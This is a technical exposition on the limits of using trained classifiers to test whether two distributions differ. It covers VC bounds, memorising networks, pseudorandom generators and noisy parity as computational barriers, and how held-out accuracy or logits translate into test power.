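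Gerber and colleagues conclude that people who train a classifier for a test should maximize the test's power rather than the classifier's accuracy. Michel and Näf's random forest is a practical example, since it found a difference only after they raised its cutoff to 0.7. But the proofs cover classifiers designed for particular families of distributions, not neural networks trained in the usual way. Exact repeats also help little with photographs, because two independent photographs are almost never identical.

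### Choosing among many rules

Most real differences have more pattern than a random split into two piles, so a learner can look for a rule that covers items it has never seen. But it may choose a rule that fits the training draws only by luck.

Suppose a learner can check 10,000 yes-or-no features of a photograph. One of them distinguishes P from Q with 51% accuracy, and the others are useless. With 10,000 training draws from each distribution, the useful feature matches about 10,200 of the 20,000 labels. A typical useless feature matches about 10,000, give or take 70, but the best-fitting useless feature will match about 10,270 by chance. A learner that picks the best-fitting feature will therefore usually pick a useless one and score 50% on held-out draws.

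With ten times as much data, the learner picks the useful feature, because it matches about 102,000 of the 200,000 labels, while the best useless feature matches only about 100,900 by chance.

This is the idea behind uniform convergence: with enough draws, the measured advantage of every rule in a class is close to its true advantage, all at the same time. For one fixed rule, the chance that its measured advantage is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−nε²). With M rules, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most M times as large. To make this chance small, n has to be about:

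(ln M) / ε²

The logarithm helps enormously. Squaring the number of rules only doubles the amount of data.

Many classes contain infinitely many rules, so for them we use the VC dimension d instead of M. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of items that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "output 'Q' if the number is in this interval" have d = 2, because an interval can contain either of two points, both or neither, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

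A class with VC dimension d can label a sample of s items in at most about s^d different ways when s is much larger than d. This is far fewer than 2^s, so an infinite class behaves much like a finite one. The full argument shows that about d/ε² draws are enough to estimate the advantage of every rule in the class to within ε, whatever P and Q are. Livni and Mansour note that finding a nearly best rule also requires that many draws in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

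The choice of class involves a trade-off. The class of all subsets of N items contains the best rule for any P and Q, but its VC dimension is N. The class of single items, with rules like "output 'Q' if the item is this string", needs much less data but can miss nearly all of the difference between P and Q. For the two random piles, the best rule in that class has an advantage of 2/N, or about two in a trillion.

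### A network with a million parameters

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of a network of ReLU units, the most common kind, can be as high as W × L × log W, up to a constant factor, where W is the number of parameters and L is the number of layers. For a million parameters and ten layers, that is around 200 million. Estimating every advantage to within 0.01 would then take about two trillion draws from each distribution.

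Counting the possible networks gives a smaller number. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32 million) different networks. The natural logarithm of that is about 22 million, so (ln M)/ε² comes to about 220 billion draws from each distribution.

The VC figure is higher because it allows parameters with unlimited precision. To prove that the dimension can be this large, Bartlett and colleagues construct a network that stores a long list of labels in the binary digits of a single parameter and reads them off in later layers. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a network like this.

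Networks of this size regularly learn from datasets with far fewer than 220 billion draws. The formulas give a number of draws that is always enough but not always necessary, because it has to cover every network in the class and every possible pair of distributions, including pairs with no pattern.

A classifier can learn a simple difference from very little data. A 256×256 colour photograph contains 196,608 brightness values. Suppose one of them is always high in Q and always low in P, and the rest are high or low at random. After 12 draws from each distribution, the chance that any of the others matches all 24 labels is only about 1%. A learner that tries single values first will almost certainly find the right one from these 24 draws, even if it could also have used any of the 2^(32 million) networks.

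Some differences, however, do need that much data, even when the network can represent them perfectly. If we randomly split 200 million items into two piles, and the class of networks can label those items in every possible way, then some setting of the parameters separates the piles without error. But the limit of ½ + n/N still applies, so three million training draws from each pile give an expected accuracy of at most 51.5%.

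An analyst therefore can't judge from the parameter count alone whether n was large enough. That also depends on how simple the difference is and whether training tends to find differences of that kind.

### Testing for a difference without learning it

An analyst may only want to know whether two distributions differ, and not need a rule that labels new draws. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies how many draws this takes when the only differences that matter are those that a restricted set of distinguishers can detect.

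Their tester knows P exactly and receives draws from an unknown Q. The class of distinguishers is fixed in advance. The tester must accept with high probability if Q is identical to P, and must reject with high probability if some distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε, meaning the bounded-class distance is above ε. If Q differs from P but no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε, either answer is fine.

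One of their examples uses medical records that list yes-or-no features of patients with a certain disease. In the general population, all combinations of these features are equally common. The test is whether some small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, picks out a group that is over-represented among the patients. Testing for every possible difference would take about 2^(f/2) records for f features, ignoring constants, which is about a million records for 40 features and about a quadrillion for 100. Testing only for differences that a small decision tree can detect takes far fewer records.

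Uniform convergence guarantees that about d/ε² draws are always enough. The tester measures how often each rule in the class outputs "Q" on the sample and compares this with the rule's known probability of doing so under P. Bun and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of draws is therefore enough to test against all circuits up to a fixed polynomial size in the input length, because the logarithm of the number of such circuits is also polynomial. This limits only the number of draws, and checking every circuit one by one would still take exponential time.

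Rademacher complexity takes P into account, whereas the VC dimension does not and so can overstate the amount of data needed. One computes it by drawing m items from P, labelling each with a fair coin toss, and finding the rule in the class that fits the labels best. The complexity is the share of labels this rule gets right minus the share it gets wrong, averaged over many repetitions. It is 1 if the class can fit every possible labelling, and it falls towards 0 as m becomes too large for the class to fit random labels well. As *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) explains, one can estimate it for a neural network by training the network on random labels, though the training may not find the best fit.

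Bun and colleagues prove a limit in each direction:

- If the complexity at m draws is at most ε/16, then m draws plus a further number of order 1/ε² are enough for a test.
- If the complexity at m draws is still above 4ε, and m isn't too small, then every test needs at least about √m draws.

The first result also applies when the analyst has only draws from P and Q, as in a classifier two-sample test, provided the complexity is that small for at least one of them.

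The proof of the second result uses another version of the two random piles. Suppose we draw m items from P and colour each one red or blue by tossing a coin. Since the class can fit random labels fairly well, it will almost always contain a rule that outputs "Q" noticeably more often on one colour than on the other. Then P can't be close to both the red items and the blue items, and by symmetry the red items are far from P at least 49% of the time. A correct tester that receives random draws from the red items must therefore reject at least 48% of the time, after allowing for its own errors.

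But if the tester receives only a small multiple of √m draws, they probably won't include the same red item twice, for the same reason that a small group of people probably has no shared birthday. Without repeats, these draws look exactly like fresh draws from P, so the tester must accept them at least 97% of the time and can't reliably reject them.

The gap between √m and m is large. If a network could fit any labelling of a million draws from P, this result would only show that a test needs around a thousand draws. A better formula of the same kind can't close the gap, because Bun and colleagues show that different classes fall at different ends of it. Some classes with a VC dimension of about d need nearly d draws for a test. But for unions of k intervals on a line, about √k draws are enough for a test, while learning takes about k.

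A sample can be large enough to show that two distributions differ but too small to train an accurate classifier. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into two million equal cells. P is uniform on the whole interval, and Q is uniform on a random half of the cells. About 25 pairs share a cell among 10,000 draws from P, compared with about 50 among 10,000 draws from Q, so someone who knows the cell boundaries can easily tell that Q isn't uniform on the whole interval. But a classifier trained on 10,000 draws from each distribution has seen only about 1% of Q's cells, so its expected accuracy is at most about 50.25%, compared with 75% for the best possible classifier.

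Bun and colleagues also show when training a classifier is a valid way to run their test. The lowest error rate in a class is ½ − ½ × the bounded-class distance, the same formula as for total variation. If some rule in the class has an advantage above 0.1, the lowest error rate is below 45%. Their learner returns a classifier with an error rate within 2 percentage points of the lowest, or returns no classifier because the data clearly doesn't fit P, in which case the tester rejects. Any classifier it returns therefore has a true error rate below 47%. With enough held-out draws, the measured error rate will be below 48.25%, which the tester can use as its cutoff.

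Everything here rests on the learner's guarantee, which ordinary neural network training doesn't have.

### When the network is too small

More data helps only if the network can represent a useful rule. This became an issue in 2017 for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were then one of the main methods for producing artificial images. A GAN trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones, until the discriminator does no better than guessing. According to the standard analysis at the time, the generator's distribution must then be close to the real one, provided the discriminator and the training set are large enough.

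*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that a discriminator of limited size can almost entirely miss a difference between P and Q. As in the earlier example of photographs, Q picks at random from a list of draws from P. If the list is long enough, uniform convergence guarantees that every network with W parameters outputs "Q" almost as often on draws from P as on draws from the list. A list of about W/ε² items, times a logarithmic factor, keeps every such network's advantage below ε.

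For a discriminator with a million 32-bit parameters and ε = 0.01, the counting argument gives a list of about 110 billion images, far fewer than the roughly 2^(1.6 million) possible 256×256 colour images. A generator that could produce only the images on the list would miss practically everything in P, yet no discriminator of that size could tell its output from P with more than 50.5% accuracy.

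Arora and colleagues point out that more samples don't help the discriminator, because it is too small. A small classifier has the same problem with the two piles of 40-bit strings, on top of the shortage of data. For nearly every way of dividing the strings into piles, no network with a million 32-bit parameters has an advantage of even 0.01, so such a network would stay near chance even with unlimited training data. A lookup table with a trillion entries could eventually learn which pile each string is in.

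The theorem shows that some narrow distribution fools every small discriminator, but not that generators learn one in practice. A follow-up, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), tested for this by training a GAN with eight discriminators of increasing size and keeping the other settings fixed. The variety of the generated images grew almost in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off. This fits the theory, but it was only a "crude first test" with a single type of network, and the levelling off may have happened because the discriminators grew wider but not deeper.

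### When the network memorises its training draws

A large network can learn the right label for every training draw without learning anything that applies to new ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) trained several standard networks on images whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks reached zero error on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Networks could also fit random labels when the images were replaced with random pixels.

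The same thing happens in a classifier two-sample test when P and Q are identical, because the labels are then random. But a large enough network would also memorise its training draws from the two random piles and score about 50% on held-out draws, so an analyst can't tell from a perfect training score which case applies.

The held-out score is near 50% because memorised labels provide very little information about other items. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compares networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels. The networks agree on the training images but give substantially different answers on new ones. If a network's answer to a new draw is unrelated to the draw's source, the answer will be right half the time.

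Memorising can also make it harder to learn a difference that exists. Once a network fits all its training labels, its training error is close to zero and provides little signal for finding a better rule. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, a network could fit all 20,000 labels using chance patterns and give the one useful feature hardly any weight.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports that when only some of the labels are random, networks can learn the real pattern in the rest while memorising the random ones. So a perfect training score doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing, and only the held-out draws can show whether it has learned the pattern.

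The discriminators in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) labelled over 98% of the real photographs in their training set as real, but only 50% to 55% of real photographs they hadn't seen. The paper calls the accuracy on unseen photographs no better than random guessing and concludes that the discriminators had memorised the training set. It doesn't treat this as a defect, because a discriminator in a GAN is meant to help train the generator, not to judge new images.

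The evidence for memorisation is strong, because both sets of photographs came from the same collection and the discriminators classified them very differently. But the 50% to 55% accuracy was measured only on real photographs, so it isn't the accuracy of a two-sample test. If a discriminator also labelled 90% of new generated images correctly, its overall accuracy would be at least 70%, well above chance.

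## Are there differences that no efficient classifier can find?

Such differences exist if the standard assumptions of cryptography hold. Some pairs of distributions are easy to sample from and almost completely different, yet no classifier trained in a feasible amount of time would do noticeably better than guessing at telling them apart. More data doesn't help, because the obstacle is the amount of computation.

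### Strings stretched from a short seed

The earlier pseudorandom generator example gives one such pair. P is uniform over 200-bit strings, and Q is the output of a fast program that stretches a random 100-bit seed to 200 bits. The total variation distance between P and Q is almost exactly 1, but no efficient classifier can tell them apart.

The program is public, so a classifier could run it on every seed and output "Q" if any seed produces the given string. This rule is almost always right, but a computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need about 40,000 years to get through them all. Storing outputs in advance doesn't help much either, because a list of a trillion outputs would contain only about one in 10^18 draws from Q.

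No training method that runs in feasible time can produce a classifier, neural network or otherwise, that tells P from Q noticeably better than chance. Anyone can make labelled examples by tossing coins for P, and by tossing coins and running the generator on them for Q. A single program could therefore make its own training set, train a network on it, and classify an unknown string. If the network did noticeably better than chance, the program would be a feasible distinguisher, and the generator wouldn't be pseudorandom. Larger batches don't help either, because the hybrid argument applies whenever both distributions are easy to sample.

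### When such pairs exist

A counting argument shows, without any unproven assumption, that some pairs of distributions are far apart but computationally indistinguishable. It doesn't guarantee that an efficient program can sample from them. *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich, 1990) proves that such pairs with both distributions efficiently sampleable exist if and only if pseudorandom generators exist.

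One direction is the example above. For the other, Goldreich starts with any two samplable distributions, X and Y, that differ by a noticeable amount but that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Taking large batches of draws pushes the total variation distance close to 1, and by the hybrid argument the batches are still computationally indistinguishable. Now consider two ways of making a labelled dataset:

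- Toss a coin to choose X or Y, draw a batch from it, and attach the correct label.
- Draw the batch in the same way, but attach a label chosen by a second coin toss.

An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the correct label from the batch, so a correct label adds almost no randomness, while a random label adds one bit. Yet no efficient algorithm can tell the correctly labelled dataset from the randomly labelled one, so the correctly labelled dataset appears to contain more randomness than it does. Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby had already shown how to turn such a gap into a pseudorandom generator by combining many copies and applying hash functions.

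The two datasets that matter in a classifier two-sample test are the one with correct labels and the one with shuffled labels. An efficient learner does no better when trained on the first than on the second.

The theorem doesn't rely on any unproven assumption, since it only states that two claims are equivalent. If pseudorandom generators didn't exist, then for any two samplable distributions that differ noticeably, some efficient algorithm would detect the difference, at least for infinitely many input lengths. That algorithm could depend on how the distributions were generated, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that someone with only samples would find it.

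### Training a language model on pseudorandom text

Instead of training a classifier, an analyst could train a language model on draws from Q and check whether the model assigns them a higher probability than the uniform distribution does. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves that this can't work for the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. The proof covers any model that can efficiently compute the probability of a given string. Language models fit this description reasonably well, because multiplying their next-word probabilities gives the probability of a whole text.

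Let μ(x) be the model's probability for an n-bit string x, and define:

f(x) = log₂(2⁻ⁿ / μ(x))

f(x) is positive where the model gives x less probability than the uniform distribution does, and negative where it gives more. If the model has learned something about Q, f should have a negative average on draws from Q. But f is efficient to compute, so its average on draws from Q must be almost the same as on truly random strings, or f could be used to distinguish the two. On truly random strings, the average of f is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the uniform distribution from the model, a standard measure of mismatch that is never negative. So the average on draws from Q can't be noticeably negative.

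With 100-bit seeds and 200-bit outputs, a perfect model of Q would beat the uniform distribution by about 100 bits per string. The theorem shows that an efficient model can gain only a negligible amount. Any efficient model that does at least as well on Q as the uniform distribution must be almost uniform, so it treats the generator's output as noise. The proof assumes that the generator is secure against polynomial-size circuits, which can have any fixed set of trained weights built in. It also assumes that the model never gives a string an absurdly small probability, which the last layer of a language model normally ensures.

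Fortnow also gives an example where a good model exists but nobody can find it. Suppose each draw from Q is a random block of text paired with its encryption under a cipher such as AES with one fixed secret key, and each draw from P is a pair of unrelated random blocks. A small network with the key in its weights could tell the two apart almost perfectly, but learning those weights from examples would mean breaking the cipher.

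With the cipher, a feasible distinguisher exists, and the only difficulty is learning it. This differs from the generator with a fresh seed for each draw, where no choice of weights would let a network of feasible size tell the two distributions apart.

### A hidden parity

The cipher is too complicated to analyse by hand, but a much simpler secret has a similar effect. Suppose P is uniform over all strings of d bits, and Q is uniform over the strings in which a hidden subset of the positions contains an even number of 1s. For example, if d is 3 and the hidden subset is the first and third positions, Q produces 000, 010, 101 and 111.

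The best rule outputs "Q" if the hidden subset has even parity. It is right on every draw from Q and on half the draws from P, so the total variation distance is ½ and the best possible accuracy is 75%. The difference is hard to find without knowing the subset. If the subset has 50 positions, any 49 of them are distributed exactly like fair coin tosses under both P and Q.

Linear algebra can still find the hidden subset. Each draw from Q has even parity on that subset, but on any other non-empty subset it has even parity only half the time, so each draw eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. With d = 100 there are 2^100 subsets, and after 110 draws from Q the chance that any wrong one survives is less than one in a thousand. Each draw gives a linear equation modulo 2, so we can find the hidden subset by solving 110 equations, which takes about a million elementary steps,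 instead of checking every subset.

A neural network could represent the rule too, since about fifty hidden units are enough to compute the parity of 50 bits. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which computes how the average error on a batch would change if each parameter changed slightly, then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For parity, these computed changes give almost no information about the rule.

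For one parameter, let g(x) be this rate of change on a string x with the label "Q". Let χ(x) be +1 if the hidden subset has even parity in x and −1 otherwise. Since Q gives even strings twice their usual probability and odd strings none, the average of g over Q equals the average of g(x)(1 + χ(x)) over all strings. Only one part of this depends on the hidden subset:

average of g(x)χ(x) over all d-bit strings

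There is one such average for each subset. The χ functions of different subsets are uncorrelated, and by Parseval's theorem the squares of all 2^d averages add up to the average of g(x)². If the average of g(x)² is at most 1, a typical one of the 2^d averages is no larger than 2^(−d/2), which is about 10⁻¹⁵ for d = 100. Chance variation in a batch of B draws is around 1/√B, so it would take roughly 10^30 draws to distinguish the signal from the noise. With fewer draws, training proceeds just as it would if P and Q were identical.

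Small subsets are a different matter. There are only 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions out of 100, so the same calculation allows a signal of about 1/400, which a few hundred thousand draws can reveal. (The argument also covers only ordinary training on averaged batches. The gradient from a single example can still contain every bit of that example, so someone could contrive a network whose training carries out the linear algebra.)

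The algebra also fails when there is noise. Suppose 10% of the draws from Q have odd parity on the hidden subset. The best possible accuracy falls only slightly, to 70%, but one equation in ten is now false, and solving the system requires adding equations together, which spreads the errors. For d = 100, a computer can still repeatedly choose 99 draws at random, solve the system, and check the answer against the other draws, because about one choice in 34,000 contains no false equation. For d = 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 5 × 10^45. Better methods exist, but cryptographers have long assumed that none is efficient when d is large. They call this problem learning parity with noise.

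| Difference between P and Q | Best possible accuracy | Could a small network represent the best rule? | Does ordinary training find it? | Can any efficient algorithm learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 50 hidden bits out of 100 | 75% | Yes | No | Yes, by linear algebra |
| Parity of 500 hidden bits out of 1,000, with 10% noise | 70% | Yes | No | Cryptographers assume not |
| Cipher with a fixed secret key | Almost 100% | Yes | Cryptographers assume not | Cryptographers assume not |
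| Pseudorandom generator with fresh seeds | Almost 100% | Cryptographers assume not | Cryptographers assume not | Cryptographers assume not |

A network's failure on the noiseless parity only shows a weakness of the training method, since a short program could do better. For the noisy version, nobody has published an efficient algorithm or proved that none exists. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

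### Neural networks that act as pseudorandom generators

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) connect ciphers and parities to image generators in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. They study whether a generator that can fool every discriminator of reasonable size must be close to its target distribution.

Arora and colleagues had shown that a long enough list of images can fool every discriminator of a given size, but a larger discriminator could still catch it. Chen and colleagues prove something stronger, under a cryptographic assumption. For a wide range of target distributions, there is a generator network with a fixed number of layers that no discriminator of polynomial size can tell from the target, even if the discriminator is much larger and deeper than the generator. (The discriminator's output also mustn't change too steeply when its input changes.)

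The distance between generator and target here is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation would be too strict for continuous data, because two distributions can have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, even if every point of one lies right next to a point of the other. The generator's Wasserstein distance from its target stays above a fixed positive value, so the two really are different.

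Suppose the target distribution is the output of a network H given random numbers. The new generator turns its own random input into a short string of m bits, stretches the string with a pseudorandom generator, packs the result into numbers, and passes them to H. Any discriminator that could tell this output from the target could also be used, together with H, to tell pseudorandom bits from random ones. The two distributions still differ, because m bits allow at most 2^m outputs and the theorem applies only to targets too varied for 2^m points to approximate.

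The theorem needs a *local* pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. An ordinary pseudorandom generator wouldn't be enough, because the usual way of turning a deep circuit into a neural network produces a network whose output changes extremely steeply. The generator would then belong to a more powerful class of networks than the discriminators, and its success would be less surprising. Chen and colleagues call the existence of local generators a standard assumption, and cite a design by Goldreich that has withstood several families of attack.

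They also tested Goldreich's design on real networks. Each of the 200 output bits depended on 5 bits of a 50-bit seed. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, to separate these outputs from random 200-bit strings. On test data, all four had a higher loss than a network that always outputs 50%.

This experiment is much weaker evidence than the theorem. A 50-bit seed has only about 10^15 possible values, so a computer that checked a billion per second could try them all in 13 days. A feasible distinguisher therefore exists, and the experiment, like the noiseless parity, is a case where ordinary training missed a difference that another method could find. Longer seeds would make the search infeasible, but the claim that no other method works would then depend on the assumption.

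### The assumptions at the end of 2026

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. If P = NP, they don't, because a fast algorithm for NP problems could decide whether any seed produces a given string. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow describes P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026. He believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Even a proof that P ≠ NP might not show that pseudorandom generators exist, since a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on the typical instances that a generator produces.

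It is also hard to prove results about neural networks alone. Chen and colleagues show that an assumption-free proof that an explicit generator fools even shallow discriminators only slightly larger than their input would also establish new limits on a simple type of circuit. When they wrote, no one had improved the best known limit of that kind for more than two decades.

Two developments in late 2026 bear on assumptions of this sort. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true, and it held that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT, and its versions with longer clauses, in a time of about:

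2^O(n log log n / √log n)

This applies directly to local generators. If each output bit depends on five seed bits, then deciding whether any seed produces a given string is a SAT problem with one variable per seed bit and clauses of at most five variables. For long enough seeds, the algorithm is faster than 2^(cn) for every fixed c, so we can no longer assume that breaking a local generator takes fully exponential time. But Chen and colleagues' theorem is unaffected, because it assumes only that circuits of polynomial size can't break the generator, and the new algorithm is far slower than polynomial.

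The refutation has weaker consequences for pseudorandom generators in general, because rewriting another problem as 3-SAT can add so many variables that the algorithm gives no speedup, as happens with the travelling salesman problem. A practical attack is also unlikely. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the SAT solvers already in use.

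The other development concerns learning with errors (LWE), a relative of noisy parity that also hides a secret in noisy linear equations but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number. Many newer encryption schemes use structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, because they allow shorter keys. On 30 November, Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) described an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that solves both in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Aaronson was writing before Anthropic had released the paper, and assumed it was correct. LWE without the extra structure was apparently unaffected. The algorithm would at first be impractically slow even on a quantum computer, and because it needs one, it doesn't give a classifier on ordinary hardware any new way to tell distributions apart.

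Less is public about the weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses are in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards that the US agency NIST has adopted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the statement doesn't name the vulnerable algorithms and that the companies won't publish their methods. So outsiders can't tell whether any particular pseudorandom generator is affected. But it is much more likely that pseudorandom generators exist than that any one design is secure, because a single secure one-way function is enough to build one.

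### Does natural data hide anything this way?

One could reasonably object that natural data, such as photographs, isn't encrypted. Chen and colleagues partly agree, and think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to ever produce a generator like theirs. They add that if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a generator's output from the target, the output should be good enough for any practical use, since those uses presumably run in polynomial time too.

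Mathematical results also support the idea that realistic data is easier to learn from. Theorists usually require a learner to succeed on every possible distribution, including ones that no feasible process could produce. In *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) require success only on distributions that a reasonably small program can sample from. They construct a class of rules that takes exponentially many draws to learn in the usual setting but only polynomially many in theirs.

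The construction uses a large set of strings, H, so irregular that a small program can hardly draw from it except by storing individual members. The rules in the class can label the strings in H in any way, and they label all other strings 0. If strings are drawn uniformly from H, a learner has to see a large share of the set, because knowing the label of one string doesn't help it predict the label of another. But when a small program generates the strings, nearly all those that fall in H come from the limited number it has stored. The learner can then memorise the labels it has seen and answer 0 for everything else.

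This result needs no unproven assumption, but its rules are too complex for any small circuit to compute. For rules that small circuits can compute, Blanc and colleagues get a similar separation by assuming that one-way functions exist and relying on a new conjecture that H can be chosen so that membership is easy to check. In some of their examples, a modest increase in the size of the sampling program removes the advantage and brings back the exponential requirement.

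The two random piles from earlier are also unrealistic in this sense, because for nearly every way of dividing the items, a program that draws from one pile would need an enormous table. A pseudorandom function can replace the table. It uses a short secret key to assign each item a bit that looks like a coin toss, and the bit decides the item's pile. A small program with the key can then draw from either pile by picking random items until one has the right bit. A learner without the key does no better than it did with the random piles, since otherwise it could tell the function from real coin tosses.

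Two distributions can therefore be easy to sample from but hard to tell apart. How hard depends partly on whether anything in the data acts like a secret key. If two customer databases differ only in a properly encrypted field, no feasible amount of training will reveal the difference. Photographs from two ordinary cameras are much less likely to pose this problem, although no theorem rules it out.

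## How much does a score near 50% rule out?

Suppose a network is trained to tell which of two cameras took a photograph, and it labels 50.4% of the held-out photographs correctly. With 1,000 held-out photographs, guessing would score at least this well about 41% of the time. With 100,000, it would do so about 0.6% of the time, and the score would be good evidence that the two sets of photographs differ.

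### From a score to a verdict

Lopez-Paz and Oquab compare the number of held-out draws the trained classifier labels correctly with what chance would produce if P = Q.

If P = Q, an item contains no information about its label, so the number of correct answers on m held-out items has the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many heads as the classifier got correct answers. The analyst concludes that P and Q differ if the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%. When P = Q, this happens at most about 5% of the time, however bad the classifier is.

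The coin-toss calculation assumes that the held-out draws are independent. A thousand frames from ten videos provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated photographs. For dependent draws, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest a permutation test, among other options. In this test, the analyst reshuffles the labels many times and counts how often the score is at least as high as it was with the real labels. With video frames, the reshuffling has to keep all frames from one video under the same label.

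### How many held-out draws a small difference needs

Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + g. The measured accuracy varies around this value with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). To keep false alarms at 5%, the test should report a difference only if the score is at least 1.645 standard deviations above ½. For the score to clear that cutoff 80% of the time, the true accuracy has to be another 0.842 standard deviations higher. So:

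g = (1.645 + 0.842) / (2√m)

Solving for m gives about 1.55/g². Lopez-Paz and Oquab's general formula for the power gives the same answer when g is small.

| True accuracy | Advantage | Held-out draws for 80% power | Lowest score that counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 620 | 53.3% |
| 51% | 0.02 | 15,500 | 50.7% |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 1.55 million | 50.07% |

Michel and Näf tested their random forest on 20,000 held-out draws. At that sample size, accuracy must reach about 50.6% to count as evidence of a difference, but the best possible classifier for their example is only 50.5% accurate. Even with that classifier, the accuracy test would miss the difference more often than not.

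### Dividing the data between training and testing

Every draw used for training is one fewer for the held-out set. In the earlier example with 10,000 yes-or-no features, 10,000 training draws from each distribution were too few to find the one useful feature, so no number of held-out draws would have helped. Once the learner has found that feature, which is right 51% of the time, about 15,500 held-out draws in total are enough to distinguish its accuracy from 50%. An analyst with 100,000 draws from each distribution could hold out 8,000 of each and train on the rest.

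*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) analyses how to divide N draws between training and testing for the neural network test it introduces. The paper's lower bound on the test's power is highest when the training set grows roughly in proportion to N^(3/4). With 16 times as much data, the training set should be only about 8 times as large. This result assumes perfect optimisation and leaves the constant of proportionality unknown, so it doesn't determine how to split any particular dataset.

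Splitting the data does the most harm when one of the samples is small. *LOTTERY* (2026) explains that the training part is then so small that the network mostly learns noise, and the held-out part is so small that the cutoff becomes unreliable.

*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) uses cross-fitting to lose less data. The analyst divides the data into several parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others, so every draw is used for both training and testing. The scores are then no longer independent, and the proof that the test is valid requires a stable training procedure, meaning that changing one training draw has little effect on the result.

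Paik, Celentano and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks*, use all the data for both fitting and testing, without splitting it. Their statistic is the largest difference in average output between the two samples that a two-layer network with limited weights can produce. This will be above zero even if P = Q, because the network can fit chance patterns. The analyst therefore runs the same optimiser on many copies of the data with shuffled labels, and reports a difference only if the real labels give a larger value than nearly all the shuffled ones. The false alarm rate stays correct even if the optimiser never finds the true maximum, but repeating the optimisation for every shuffle adds computation.

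### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose a classifier is right on 50.3% of m = 10,000 held-out draws. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.98/√m either way, from 49.3% to 51.3%, so the classifier's advantage is unlikely to be above 0.026.

This limit applies only to the one trained network, however many held-out draws there are. The lower end of the interval also gives a lower limit on the total variation distance. If the score had been 53%, the interval would run from 52% to 54%, and the distance would be at least 0.04. The upper end gives no upper limit on the distance, as the pseudorandom generator shows.

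Since two real distributions are almost never identical, Chen and Lei test whether the difference is larger than a tolerance δ that the analyst chooses. They use this to check whether a model's predicted label probabilities match real labels. A positive result is more useful than in an ordinary test because it shows the difference is big enough to matter. But a negative result doesn't show that the difference is below δ, since the trained distinguisher may have missed a larger one.

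### Using the classifier's confidence

Accuracy counts a confident answer and a near-guess equally. Suppose the network classifies 10,000 held-out draws, half from P and half from Q. It is very unsure about 9,900 of them and gets half of those right. It confidently labels the other 100 "Q", and 90 of them are from Q. Its total is 4,950 + 90 = 5,040 correct answers, or 50.4%, which is less than one standard deviation above chance. Yet if P and Q were identical, a 90 to 10 split among the confident answers would essentially never happen.

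*Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019) replaces accuracy with the average logit of the held-out draws from Q minus the average for those from P. If the network assigns a draw a probability q of coming from Q, the draw's logit is log(q/(1 − q)), which is zero for a pure guess and far from zero for a confident answer. If the 100 confident answers have a logit of 3 and the rest have logits of 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the difference in averages is about 0.048, which is nearly eight standard deviations from zero.

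To set the cutoff, the analyst shuffles the held-out labels a few hundred times and recomputes the difference each time. This is fast because the network has already produced all the logits and needs no retraining.

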